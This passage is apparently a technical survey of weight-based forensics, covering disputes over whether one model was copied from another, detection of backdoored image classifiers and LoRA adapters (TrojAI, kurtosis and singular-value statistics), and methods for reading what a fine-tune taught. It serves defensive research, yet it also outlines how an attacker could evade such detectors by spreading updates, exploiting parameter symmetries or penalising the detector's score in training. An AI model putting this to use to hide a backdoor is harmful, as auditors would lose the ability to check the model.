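| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The figure for Solar Open and GLM is an average over layers. The highest value in any layer was 0.99, the number cited in the original claim, but the unrelated Phi model also reached 0.99. Inherited gains should match much better between layers at the same depth than between layers at different depths. The average cosine between Solar Open and GLM was nearly the same in both cases, at 0.950 for the same depth and 0.940 for different depths.

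Sionic AI concluded that the gains cannot establish derivation, which removed the support for the accusation. But the low correlation does not prove that the models are independent. Reordering the residual stream also reorders the gains, so a disguised copy would have a correlation near zero with the original too. Folding sets every gain to 1, so two unrelated models with folded gains would have a cosine of exactly 1 and an undefined correlation. The gains that Sionic AI compared make up only about 0.0002% of the model's parameters.

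### Standard deviations of attention weights

The July 2025 accusation against Huawei, which the company denied, used a different statistic. The anonymous group behind it computed the standard deviation of the entries in each layer's query, key, value and output matrices, then compared how these values change from layer to layer in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group reported a correlation of 0.927, well above the range for unrelated pairs of models. The original Solar Open claim had no such baseline.

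The entries of a weight matrix average roughly zero, so their standard deviation is approximately the matrix's Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the number of entries. Reordering rows or columns preserves it, and so does rotation once the normalization gains are folded into the adjacent weight matrices. Rescaling can change it, because a supplier can multiply a layer's query matrix by any positive number and divide its key matrix by the same number without changing the layer's output.

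Suppose the query matrices of two four-layer models have standard deviations in the proportions (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 3, 4, 5), which have a correlation of 0.98. Multiplying the first model's query matrices by 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and dividing its key matrices by the same factors, leaves the function it computes unchanged. But its query profile becomes (4, 4, 3, 2), and the correlation falls to −0.87. Rescaling can also make unrelated models look related. Each layer can be rescaled by one factor for queries and keys, one for values and outputs, and one for the normalization gains, which together can give three of its four attention matrices any standard deviations.

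The statistic can mislead even when nobody has disguised anything. The two profiles in the example correlate strongly because both rise with depth. If the weights in most models grow or shrink gradually from layer to layer, a few dozen layers provide far fewer independent data points. A correlation of 0.927 could then occur by chance more often than it would if the layers were independent.

Wang and colleagues later tested Pangu Pro MoE with GhostSpec, which rescaling within heads does not affect. Among the models they compared, it was closest to Qwen2.5-14B and one of its fine-tunes, while Yi-1.5-9B, Llama-2-13B and other unrelated models scored close to zero. They describe this as a potential connection that needs further evidence. The result makes the suspicion harder to dismiss because it comes from a different property of the weights. But singular values also depend on the shapes of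 the matrices, so the most useful baseline would be independent models with the same dimensions as Qwen2.5-14B. The order-based test, which Zhu and colleagues have also applied to individual attention matrices, could provide stronger evidence. A very small p-value would be hard to explain without inherited weights, though a large one would leave the question open.

### What a lineage claim needs

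A lineage claim should rest on an invariant, or on a comparison made after alignment, and should state which transformations the method covers, especially changes to normalization gains, which are easy to make. Zhu and colleagues tried to undo a disguise by fitting a rotation between corresponding weight matrices, but the fit also aligned independently trained models. A good match after alignment is therefore evidence of descent only if unrelated models match less well after the same procedure.

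The baseline models should be unrelated to the accused model but as similar to it as possible, with the same architecture and dimensions and similar training data. The hardest test uses two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of examples, because the resulting models are otherwise alike but neither inherits weights from the other. The comparison should also include known descendants, as the revised Solar Open analysis did with INTELLECT-3, to show that the statistic can detect inheritance.

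Finally, the claim needs an error rate, measured on models not used to choose the threshold or settings. The more models the accuser searched, the lower that rate must be. At a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate, SELF detected 97.9% of the related models in its benchmark. That may be adequate for checking one suspect, but comparing a single base model with all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face at the same false-positive rate would produce about 29,000 false matches. An accuser who found a suspect through such a search should confirm the match with a separate test, such as one based on the order of the hidden units.

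## Detecting backdoors from weights

A backdoor detector labels a model clean or poisoned without knowing the trigger. A poisoned model has a backdoor, usually because someone added examples containing the trigger to its training data. To train most weight-based detectors, an auditor collects clean and poisoned models with the same architecture, computes features from their weights and fits a classifier to the labels. Coordinates matter because the classifier compares the same feature across many models. If every model lists its hidden units in a different order, weight number 5,000 has a different role in each.

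Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a program the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity started in 2020. In each round, research teams received labeled clean and poisoned models and submitted detectors, which the program ran on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) presents the final results. The main score is the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned model above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

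Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, found that weight norms were poor predictors of whether image classifiers from round 11 were poisoned. They tested the idea that poisoned models have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger. The average Frobenius norms of clean and poisoned models overlapped so much that they predicted the label no better than chance. A more flexible classifier that used the norm of every tensor reached only 64% accuracy.

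### A linear classifier over individual weights

Huster and colleagues had more success with the individual weights. Their detector works as follows:

1. If all the models are fine-tunes of one base, subtract the base from each.
2. Divide each tensor by the standard deviation of its entries.
3. Optionally, sort the entries of each tensor.
4. Fit a classifier to each tensor separately, and keep the 25 tensors whose classifiers do best on held-out models.
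5. Within those tensors, keep the 1,000 entries that best separate clean from poisoned models on their own.
6. Fit a logistic regression, which gives the probability of poisoning as 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is a weighted sum of the 1,000 entries plus a constant.

Subtracting the same base from every model shifts them all equally, so it cannot by itself make the two groups separable. It helps because each diff is then divided by its own standard deviation. Suppose a short fine-tune moves two weights by 0.01 and 0.02, and a longer one moves them by 0.02 and 0.04. The division gives (2, 4) in both cases, so the result depends on which weights moved most and not on how far training went. Without subtraction, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in round 10 (object detection) and from 0.97 to 0.90 in round 15 (question answering).

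Selecting tensors first keeps large ones from crowding out small ones. A normalization layer with 64 weights may be more informative than an embedding matrix with 20 million, but the matrix has far more entries that look useful by chance. These chance patterns are also why the method generally needs about 50 training models. DistilBERT, a small language model, has 66 million weights. If they varied independently, about 100 of them would perfectly separate 12 clean models from 11 poisoned ones by chance. Round 9 provided only about 23 training models for each combination of task and architecture, and many detectors performed poorly. When Huster and colleagues added models from the test set to the training set, the average AUC on a separate holdout set was 0.77.

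The unsorted version used the same settings in every round and scored at least 0.89 in five of the six rounds on the program's public leaderboard. Competing methods were generally tailored to each round.

### When sorting helps and when it hurts

Sorting lists all the entries of a tensor from smallest to largest. The first feature is the tensor's smallest weight, whichever unit it belongs to, so reordering the units does not change the features. Sorting also discards which weights belong to the same unit, unlike the canonical forms that sort whole units. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) both become (0, 0, 1, 1).

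Huster and colleagues compared the detector with and without sorting on two collections of models. Those from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge were trained from random initial weights, while those from TrojAI round 11 were fine-tuned from standard pretrained models.

| Training | Architecture and task | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | Five-layer network, MNIST | 0.54 | 0.87 |
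| Random start | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| Random start | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Random start | Vision transformer, traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuned | MobileNet, street scenes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuned | ResNet, street scenes | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned | Vision transformer, street scenes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Shared coordinates can explain both halves of the table. Suppose a layer has 100 units with one weight each, all below 1, and a backdoor raises one weight to 2. In fine-tunes of a common base, the backdoor may use the same unit every time, say unit 37, whose weight then perfectly separates poisoned models from clean ones. In models with random starts, the backdoor could use any unit. Unit 37 would have the raised weight in only 1% of the poisoned models, so its AUC would be about 0.505. Sorting each model's weights in ascending order restores an AUC of 1,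 because the last entry is 2 in every poisoned model and below 1 in every clean one.

Sorting the diffs of fine-tuned models can remove useful information. For example, if clean fine-tunes raise one weight by 0.1 and lower another by 0.1, while poisoned ones do the reverse, sorting makes their diffs identical.

Some results fit this explanation less well. On the leaderboard, sorting lowered the score for the fine-tuned models of round 15 from 0.97 to 0.81 but left round 11 at 0.99, which is hard to reconcile with the drops in the table for the same round. The models in rounds 14 and 16, trained by reinforcement learning, started from random weights, yet the unsorted detector scored 1.00 and 0.89, about the same as with sorting, perhaps because poisoning shifted the average of a whole tensor. The sum of a tensor's entries does not depend on their order, and a linear classifier can compute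 it by giving every entry the same coefficient. This could also explain the perfect unsorted score on CIFAR-100.

Huster and colleagues also tried aligning the models before detection, sorting along particular dimensions, and using singular vectors, but none of these reliably did better than plain sorting. Sorting still does not fully correct for coordinate differences, because rescaling or rotating a model changes the values being sorted.

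The sorted detector can also detect backdoors with a trigger it was not trained on. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks from random starts on images of clothing. Some networks were clean, and others had a backdoor triggered by a checkerboard or a watermark. They trained detectors on one trigger and tested them on the other. The AUC was between 0.83 and 1.0 with sorting and between 0.45 and 0.63 without it.

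### Test models that differ from the training models

The detector failed in round 13, an object detection task in which the training and test models had different distributions and triggers. The unsorted version scored 0.52, and no other version scored above 0.56. Its predictions were also overconfident, with a cross-entropy (a penalty that grows when confident predictions are wrong) of 1.14, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50%. The best competing method reached 0.93 using trigger inversion, which runs the model and searches for an input that produces the hidden behavior.

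Another TrojAI team, from the International Computer Science Institute, fed a classifier summary statistics of the weights, such as extreme values, norms, ranks and eigenvalues. The classifier scored 0.75 in round 13. Its results varied even on similar tasks, with scores of 0.99 in two rounds on malware detectors and 0.72 in a third.

Weaker backdoors also cause problems for some detectors. Reese and colleagues ran the teams' detectors on models with backdoors that worked too rarely to qualify for the competition. The median AUC fell by less than 0.05 on question-answering models, but results varied widely on 12 larger language models for four detectors that had scored perfectly on the original test, and the worst dropped to roughly chance. These comparisons included detectors that run the model as well as ones that read only its weights.

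### Networks that ignore the order of units

Sorting is one fixed way to ignore the order of units. A team at SRI International tried to learn better ones, using classifiers whose structure guarantees the same output for every order. The idea is easiest to see with three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃. A general formula with terms up to second order has 13 coefficients: one constant, three for the individual numbers and nine for their products. If the result has to be the same for every order of the inputs, only four free coefficients remain:

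a + b Σxᵢ + c Σxᵢ² + d (Σxᵢ)²

The count stays at four for any larger number of inputs. For a weight matrix X whose rows and columns can each be reordered, the corresponding building blocks are sums of products with shared indices, such as

Σ Xᵢₖ Xₗₖ Xₗⱼ

over all i, j, k and l. Reordering the rows or columns only changes the order in which the terms appear. The SRI team stacked layers of such sums, with ordinary learned layers between them, to build classifiers that can represent more complicated patterns.

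The results were mixed. The table compares them with the unsorted linear detector or, for round 12, with the summary statistics.

| Round | SRI network's input | SRI AUC | Other weight-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | Histograms | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | Histograms | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| 12, PDF malware | Histograms | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 12, PDF malware | Raw weights | 0.80 | 0.99 |
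| 14, reinforcement learning | Histograms | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Most of these tests provide little evidence about learning from raw weights, because the network received only histograms of each layer's weights and eigenvalues. The team used raw weights only in round 12, where the models had a few small layers, and doing so improved the score from 0.67 to 0.80. Even ten matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 entries required more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on the team's graphics card. The SRI networks also treated the order of the layers as irrelevant, an assumption the team acknowledges may be too strong. The models in rounds 10 and 11 were fine-tuned from shared base models, so the order of the units was probably informative too.

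The team got higher scores, 0.90 in round 11 and 0.91 in round 12, from the gradients of the weights on inputs containing triggers, but the same approach scored 0.51 in round 13. An auditor who knows nothing about the trigger would also have to find such inputs first.

More recent encoders need much less memory. Kozyra and Bronstein feed their compiler's groups of jointly reordered coordinates into a single encoder that can process many architectures. They tested it on predicting network performance, not on detecting backdoors. On small vision transformers with architectures absent from training, its ranking of models by loss correlated at 0.80 with the true ranking, compared with 0.55 for the best earlier method. The encoder handles reorderings but not continuous changes of basis, and the compiler rejects models with rotary position embeddings, which rules out most current language models.

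### Outliers in the final layer

Trained detectors need labeled models, but a team at the University of California San Diego used a test that can work on a single image classifier. The team adds up the weights in each class's row of the final weight matrix and checks whether one sum is an outlier. The test applies when the trigger sends every image to one target class and the features entering the final layer are never negative, as after a ReLU. The model then has to map a much wider range of features to the target class than to the others, so the target class's row tends to accumulate positive weights.

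Row sums do not depend on the order of the units, but rescaling the units can hide the outlier. Suppose three classes have final-layer weights (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 4), which sum to 0, 0 and 5. Multiplying the second unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the rows to (1, −0.1), (−1, 0.1) and (1, 0.4). The sums are then 0.9, −0.9 and 1.4, and the third class no longer stands out. Balancing the units before computing the sums would remove the effect of this rescaling.

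### Large models

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when clean and poisoned examples are available, but is much less effective on large ones. They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. They describe detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem, and the program did not evaluate models with more than about 7 billion parameters.

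A larger model can spread a backdoor over more weights. Suppose each weight multiplies an input of 1, and the backdoor has to raise the sum of the results by 1. With 100 weights, each has to move by 0.01, and the diff has a norm of 0.1. With a million weights, each moves by 0.000001, and the norm is 0.001. The effect on the output is the same, but the smaller diff is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs.

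For a fixed dataset and type of trigger, the International Computer Science Institute's team found that detection became less accurate as models grew. Size may not be the only cause, because the models of different sizes also had different architectures. Larger models also produce more features, so the detector needs more training examples to avoid fitting noise. Task difficulty matters too. According to Reese and colleagues, a large network trained on a simple task has more unused capacity in which to hide a backdoor. In round 9's hardest task, question answering, the linear detector likewise did worse on RoBERTa than on two less complex models.

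### Natural Trojans

A clean model can also have weaknesses that resemble a backdoor. For example, it may learn to recognize cows by the grass around them, so that adding grass to another image changes the prediction. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural Trojans, or natural vulnerabilities, and warn that they make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from a sabotaged one.

To look for natural vulnerabilities, a team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory identified the clean models that at least half of the competing teams had misclassified as backdoored. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4–14% of all clean models. They tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately altered inputs to make it more robust. In round 5, half of them came from a single one of the 11 datasets. Neither pattern held in every round,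 and a false alarm does not prove that a model has a natural vulnerability, since the model may only have had an unusual training history.

The team then tested for vulnerabilities directly in the traffic-sign classifiers of round 11. It optimized small patches to make each model misread signs, and some of the patches on poisoned models were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. With those removed, the patches worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models. No patch that resembled the planted triggers succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. The team concluded that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to have distorted the competition's scores. These results support the idea of a blurred line less strongly than the program's summary suggests, at least for triggers of this kind.

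### Five statistics for LoRA adapters

LoRA adapters avoid part of the coordinate problem because all adapters for the same public base model share its coordinates, and a detector can work from the product BA.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector for adapters to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. The adapters had rank 16 and modified the query, key, value and output matrices of layer 21. For each of these four updates, the detector computes five statistics from the product BA, whose singular values are σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_r:

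- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm
- the concentration, σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σ_r)
- the entropy, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is σⱼ divided by the sum of all the singular values
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest

Singular values of 8, 1 and 1, for example, have a concentration of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64, while three equal values have a concentration of 0.33 and an entropy of 1.10. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected poisoned adapters to have higher concentration and lower entropy, because a backdoor is often one simple rule linking a trigger to a response.

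The resulting 20 numbers go into a logistic regression. For each model family, the researchers calibrated it on 400 benign adapters from eight datasets and 100 poisoned adapters. Half of the poisoned adapters used the rare token "cf" as their trigger, and half used the phrase "Important update:", with 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples poisoned. The detector made no errors on 50 new benign and 50 new poisoned adapters per family.

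With no false alarms among 50 benign adapters, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. The test adapters were also similar to those used for calibration. The poisoned ones used the same two kinds of trigger, and the benign ones were trained on four of the eight calibration datasets, though with different random seeds.

No single statistic was sufficient. The table gives the AUC of each on the calibration adapters, averaged over the four attention matrices. The researchers let either high or low values of a statistic indicate poisoning, so the AUC cannot fall below 0.5.

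| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Concentration | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

### Which of the five statistics are invariant

All five statistics depend only on the product BA, but they can change when somebody rewrites the base model and adjusts the adapter to match.

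| Change | Largest singular value, norm | Concentration, entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different factors B and A | same | same | same |
| Reordering rows or columns | same | same | same |
| Scaling a whole matrix | changes | same | same |
| Rotating the residual stream | same | same | changes |
| Moving scale out of the normalization gains | changes | changes | changes |

Kurtosis, the strongest statistic on Llama, therefore depends on the base's coordinates. It is calculated by subtracting the mean from the entries, then dividing their average fourth power by the square of their average second power. For example, an update with rows (8, 0, 0, 0) and (−8, 0, 0, 0) has an average second power of 16 and an average fourth power of 1,024, so its kurtosis is 4. A rotation of the residual stream can turn the rows into (4, 4, 4, 4) and (−4, −4, −4, −4). The average fourth power then falls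 to 256 and the kurtosis to 1, while the singular values and the other four statistics stay the same.

Kurtosis can still be a good feature for ordinary adapters. Because they share coordinates, as the unsorted weights of fine-tuned models do, a detector can use information that an invariant would discard. But if the detector was calibrated on the standard release of Llama and the adapters are for a rotated copy, such as one prepared for quantization, the auditor has to convert the updates back to the original coordinates before applying it.

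Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who does not try to evade the detector, and suggest that one who did could spread the malicious update over more singular directions. An attacker could also use parameter symmetries to change the statistics the detector measures. The attacker cannot rewrite the public base, but the adapter can include a change of basis between the value and output matrices. If the change-of-basis matrix is the identity plus a rank-1 matrix, it uses little of the adapter's rank. It can add a large singular value to the update, which could make a poisoned adapter look less concentrated. Whether that adapter would pass as clean depends on how the detector weights its 20 features.

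### Backdoors and training recipes

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found almost the opposite pattern in adapters that make Qwen2.5-1.5B classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model. For each of an adapter's 196 updates, Lelle divided the Frobenius norm by the square root of the number of entries, then computed the standard deviation of the results. The standard deviation perfectly separated 4 clean adapters from 30 poisoned ones. It ranged from 1.024 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ in the clean adapters and from 1.062 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.119 × 10⁻⁴ in the poisoned ones. Measures of how strongly a few singular values dominate had AUCs of only 0.52–0.64.

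The separation is unlikely to be luck. Lelle tried 19 statistics, and if all were uninformative, the chance that any would perfectly separate 4 adapters from 30 is below 0.1%.

The weak performance of norms in the other two studies does not contradict this result, because the studies made different comparisons. Huster and colleagues computed norms of whole weight tensors, which mostly reflect the base model. If the base has norm 100 and two diffs perpendicular to it have norms 1.00 and 1.05, the complete models have norms 100.0050 and 100.0055. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured the updates themselves, but their benign adapters covered eight datasets, including code, math and question answering. Differences between the tasks could easily hide a small effect of poisoning. Lelle's adapters all had the same task, data, rank and number of training steps, and poisoning changed the average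 norm of each type of matrix by only 0.4–2.9%.

When Lelle varied other parts of the setup, the separation weakened or the threshold stopped working. At rank 32, the statistic for clean adapters ranged from 1.255 to 1.281, about 22% higher than at rank 16, whereas poisoning at rank 16 raised it by only about 4%. The threshold from rank 16 would therefore flag every clean adapter at rank 32 and miss every poisoned one at rank 8. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter file and calibrate for it, but the learning rate, the number of training steps and the data may not be public.

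The random seed had a similar effect in Qwen2.5-7B. With 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, the AUC of the same statistic was only about 0.65, and none of the 19 statistics exceeded 0.70. The statistic ranged from 0.573 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.600 × 10⁻⁴ for adapters with one seed, whether clean or poisoned, and from 0.614 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.638 × 10⁻⁴ for those with another. The backdoors were no weaker than in the smaller model and needed fewer poisoned examples to work reliably.

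In Llama-3.2-1B, the original statistic had an AUC of 0.56, but four others, including the average norm, separated the classes perfectly. This is weak evidence because there were only three adapters of each kind. An uninformative statistic has a 1 in 10 chance of separating them perfectly, with either class scoring higher, so about two of 19 such statistics would do this by chance.

These results suggest that a detector can mistake a feature of the training recipe for a backdoor. Even Lelle's perfect result on the 1.5-billion-parameter model might reflect such a feature. The poisoned examples were attacks labeled harmless, so the adapters had to learn exceptions to an otherwise consistent rule, which may have required larger updates. Harmless exceptions or labeling mistakes might have the same effect.

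Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues offer some evidence that their detector responds to the backdoor itself. In the Llama adapters, they checked whether the main singular direction of the output update favored tokens related to the planted response, "HACKED". They recorded the position of the first such token among the top 20, or 21 if there was none. The average was 21.0 for benign adapters, 9.6 with 3% of the examples poisoned and 4.8 with 5%. With only 1% poisoned, it was 20.4, so the response was usually not visible. The detector still caught every poisoned adapter in the test set, including those with 1% poisoning, so for some of them it may have relied on something else. The benchmark description lists the datasets used for the benign adapters, but only the triggers and poisoning rates for the poisoned ones. Any systematic difference between the two groups' training data, apart from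 the poisoning, would have made the task easier.

The TrojAI results suggest that many detectors share this problem. Reese and colleagues found the detectors robust to changes in architecture and source dataset but extremely sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data.

A better test would use pairs of adapters trained with the same data, seed and settings, except that one would also be trained on examples with a trigger and the other on an equal number of harmless exceptions. The settings would vary from pair to pair, so that none of them predicted which adapters had backdoors. Detectors would still have to classify each adapter alone, because an auditor who downloads one has no matching clean version to compare it with.

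## Reading what a fine-tune taught from its diff

A backdoor classifier returns a label, but an auditor usually also wants to know what the fine-tune taught the model. Three methods published in 2025 are meant to recover this information. One monitors activations along the main directions of the diff. Another trains an adapter that makes the fine-tuned model describe how it was changed, and a third compares the activations of the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated text.

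### Monitoring the main directions of a diff

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the two matrices in each block that write to the residual stream, which are the attention output matrix and the MLP's down projection. Let Δ be the diff of one of these matrices and a the vector that the matrix multiplies. The fine-tuned matrix then writes Δa in addition to what the base matrix would have written. The singular value decomposition splits this addition into separate directions:

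Δa = σ₁(v₁ · a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · a)u₂ + …

Each vᵢ is a pattern in the matrix's input, and uᵢ is the direction that the fine-tune writes to the stream when the pattern occurs. Zhong and Raghunathan expect the directions with the largest singular values to correspond to the main new behaviors. They monitor them as follows:

1. Keep the top 20 vectors uᵢ from each diff, or 40 per block.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary chats. For each direction, record the smallest and largest cosine with the stream at any token.
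3. When the model is in use, flag any text in which a cosine falls outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

If n − 1 ordinary texts set each of t ranges, the expected rate of false alarms is at most 2t/n. The next ordinary text is equally likely to take any rank among all n, so it falls outside a given range with probability 2/n, and summing over the t ranges gives the bound. Zhong and Raghunathan leave out the last three of Llama-2-7B's 32 blocks and keep separate ranges for user and assistant text, which gives 2,320 ranges. With 45,000 calibration chats, the bound is about 10%. The measured rates were below 1%, probably in part because the same unusual texts often fall outside many ranges at once.

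The main tests used versions of Llama-2-7B with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests.

| Training | Trigger | Triggered answers flagged | False alarms on chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | four types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA | any of three phrases | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning | one phrase, or two together | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | either of two phrases | 93% | 0.60% |
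| Reinforcement learning | one phrase | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The paper's text gives a range of 93% to 100% for all nine setups, but the 67% result falls outside it. Zhong and Raghunathan blame that result on two of the trigger phrases, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary chats. But when they retrained the adapter with rarer phrases, the share of flagged answers rose only to 70%. An earlier set of full fine-tunes, trained on less consistent data, also gave lower rates of 99%, 56% and 73% for the three kinds of trigger. The method's success therefore depends partly on how researchers build the test models.

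The method also works on some models that developers have trained to forget a topic. It flagged 91% of answers about Harry Potter from one such model and 95% of answers to harmful requests from another, but only 36% of answers about hazardous biology and computer security from a third. Removing the flagged directions from the third model's activations restored 77% of the score it had lost on a biology test, which is evidence that the directions affect the model's behavior. This result required looser ranges, with a false-alarm rate of 8.5%.

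Subtracting the base is essential. When Zhong and Raghunathan took singular vectors from the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base, and allowed about 10% false alarms, the monitor caught every triggered answer in two of the five models trained by reinforcement learning but only 7% in another, which is no better than flagging texts at random.

A monitor can only flag a behavior when it occurs, which is too late for an audit before release. For such an audit, Zhong and Raghunathan ran models on a million chats and had a language model summarize the texts with the most extreme cosines for each direction. Emoji came up in the summaries for 26 directions in Qwen2.5-7B, one in OLMo 7B and two in Llama-3.1-8B. In a follow-up test with 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. But the summaries can miss whole subjects. Political content made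 up 2–4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data and appeared in none of OLMo's summaries. The method also misses a backdoor if none of the chats contain its trigger.

### Training an adapter to describe the change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a LoRA adapter that works on many fine-tunes of the same base. With the adapter attached, a fine-tuned model should answer questions about how it differs from the base. They trained it in three steps:

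1. Fine-tune the base separately on thousands of topics, using a rank-1 adapter and a randomly chosen trigger each time. One of these models compares everything to basketball, but only when the prompt starts with a code beginning with 432. On other prompts, a penalty keeps its outputs close to the base's.
2. Attach one shared rank-16 adapter to each of these models and ask, "What topic were you trained on?"
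3. Adjust only the shared adapter, so that the correct topic becomes a more likely answer.

Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 topics and tested it on 100 others. A language model scored each answer from 1 (unrelated to the true topic) to 5 (nearly identical). Across five base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, average scores ranged from 4.14 to 4.82 with the adapter. Without it, answers to the same question scored 1.08 to 1.21. Another language model, which guessed the topic from the answers to 20 ordinary questions, scored 1.38 to 2.12. This approach matched the adapter only when the 20 questions included the trigger, scoring 4.62 to 4.73. An agent that could send 20 messages of its own to both the base and the fine-tuned model did even worse than the model that read answers to the 20 fixed questions.

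The adapter also worked on diffs of higher rank than those it was trained on, but less reliably on full fine-tunes.

| Diff being described | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 4.76 | 4.82 |
| Rank 8 | 4.67 | 4.88 |
| Rank 64 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Full fine-tune | 2.75 | 4.58 |

For full fine-tunes of Qwen, 43% of the answers got the lowest score. The hidden behavior itself may have been weaker in these models, since asking for the topic with the trigger in the prompt scored only 1.88, compared with 3.28 for rank-1 fine-tunes. However, 20 questions with the trigger still scored 4.53, so the models had learned their topics. Raising the shared adapter's rank hardly helped.

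The adapter's main weakness is that it works only for the kind of change it was trained to describe. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to recover a news headline from a model fine-tuned on 100 stories about one event. It scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. On each other's tasks, the two adapters scored between 1.08 and 1.25, about the same as with no adapter. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of change to expect would need an adapter trained on a much wider variety of fine-tunes. Within a task, more training data did help, raising the average score on Qwen3-4B from 1.60 with 18 topics to 4.17 with 291 and 4.73 with 1,165.

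The method also failed to recover triggers. Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, but the adapters got none of 100 right for any of the five base models. They suggest that reporting a trigger requires running the model's trigger detector backward, while reporting a behavior only requires the model to produce some form of it.

Other evidence indicates that a diff can contain readable traces of a backdoor trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the diff of the early layers acts on it. The raw ranking is nearly useless. Rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes have a correlation of 0.78, so most of the signal comes from the base model. The method corrects for this by comparing each token's score with its average and spread over several clean fine-tunes. With this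 correction, the top token was part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. An attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method by adding the score to the training loss as a penalty, and the backdoor remained fully effective when this was done. Restoring all the scanned weights to their base values left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so the trace helps to identify the trigger but does not show where the backdoor is implemented.

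### Comparing activations on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a model fine-tuned on a narrow subject has slightly different activations even on text about something else. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, works as follows:

1. Run the base and the fine-tuned model on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts.
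2. At the middle layer, subtract the base's residual stream from the fine-tuned model's, and average over the texts. This gives one vector δ for each of the five positions.
3. Insert a scaled copy of δ into the activations for a short prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and record which tokens it predicts.
4. Add a scaled copy of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary questions, which pushes its answers toward the subject of the fine-tune.

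For example, for a model trained to give risky financial advice, the third step produced tokens such as "stocks", "investments" and "high". In the fourth step, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced advice on growth stocks.

Minder and colleagues tested whether these clues identify the purpose of a fine-tune by giving them to an agent based on GPT-5. Another language model graded the agent's description of the fine-tune from 1 to 5. The 33 test models had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers had trained 20 of them on false facts, six on harmful advice, six to play a game with a secret word, and one on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats.

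| Information available to the agent | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no messages to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 messages | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 messages | 39% | 1% |

For a model trained on false facts, an agent can pass with a grade of 2 by identifying only the general topic, without noticing that anything is false. One agent got a 3 for describing technical cooking advice when the model had been trained on false instructions for baking cakes.

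Minder and colleagues suspected that δ was a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, a model can lower its loss by always favoring that subject. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the base model's component. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested, and loss on unrelated text fell in two of them. In the third, loss on unrelated text rose slightly, about as much as it did with random replacements.

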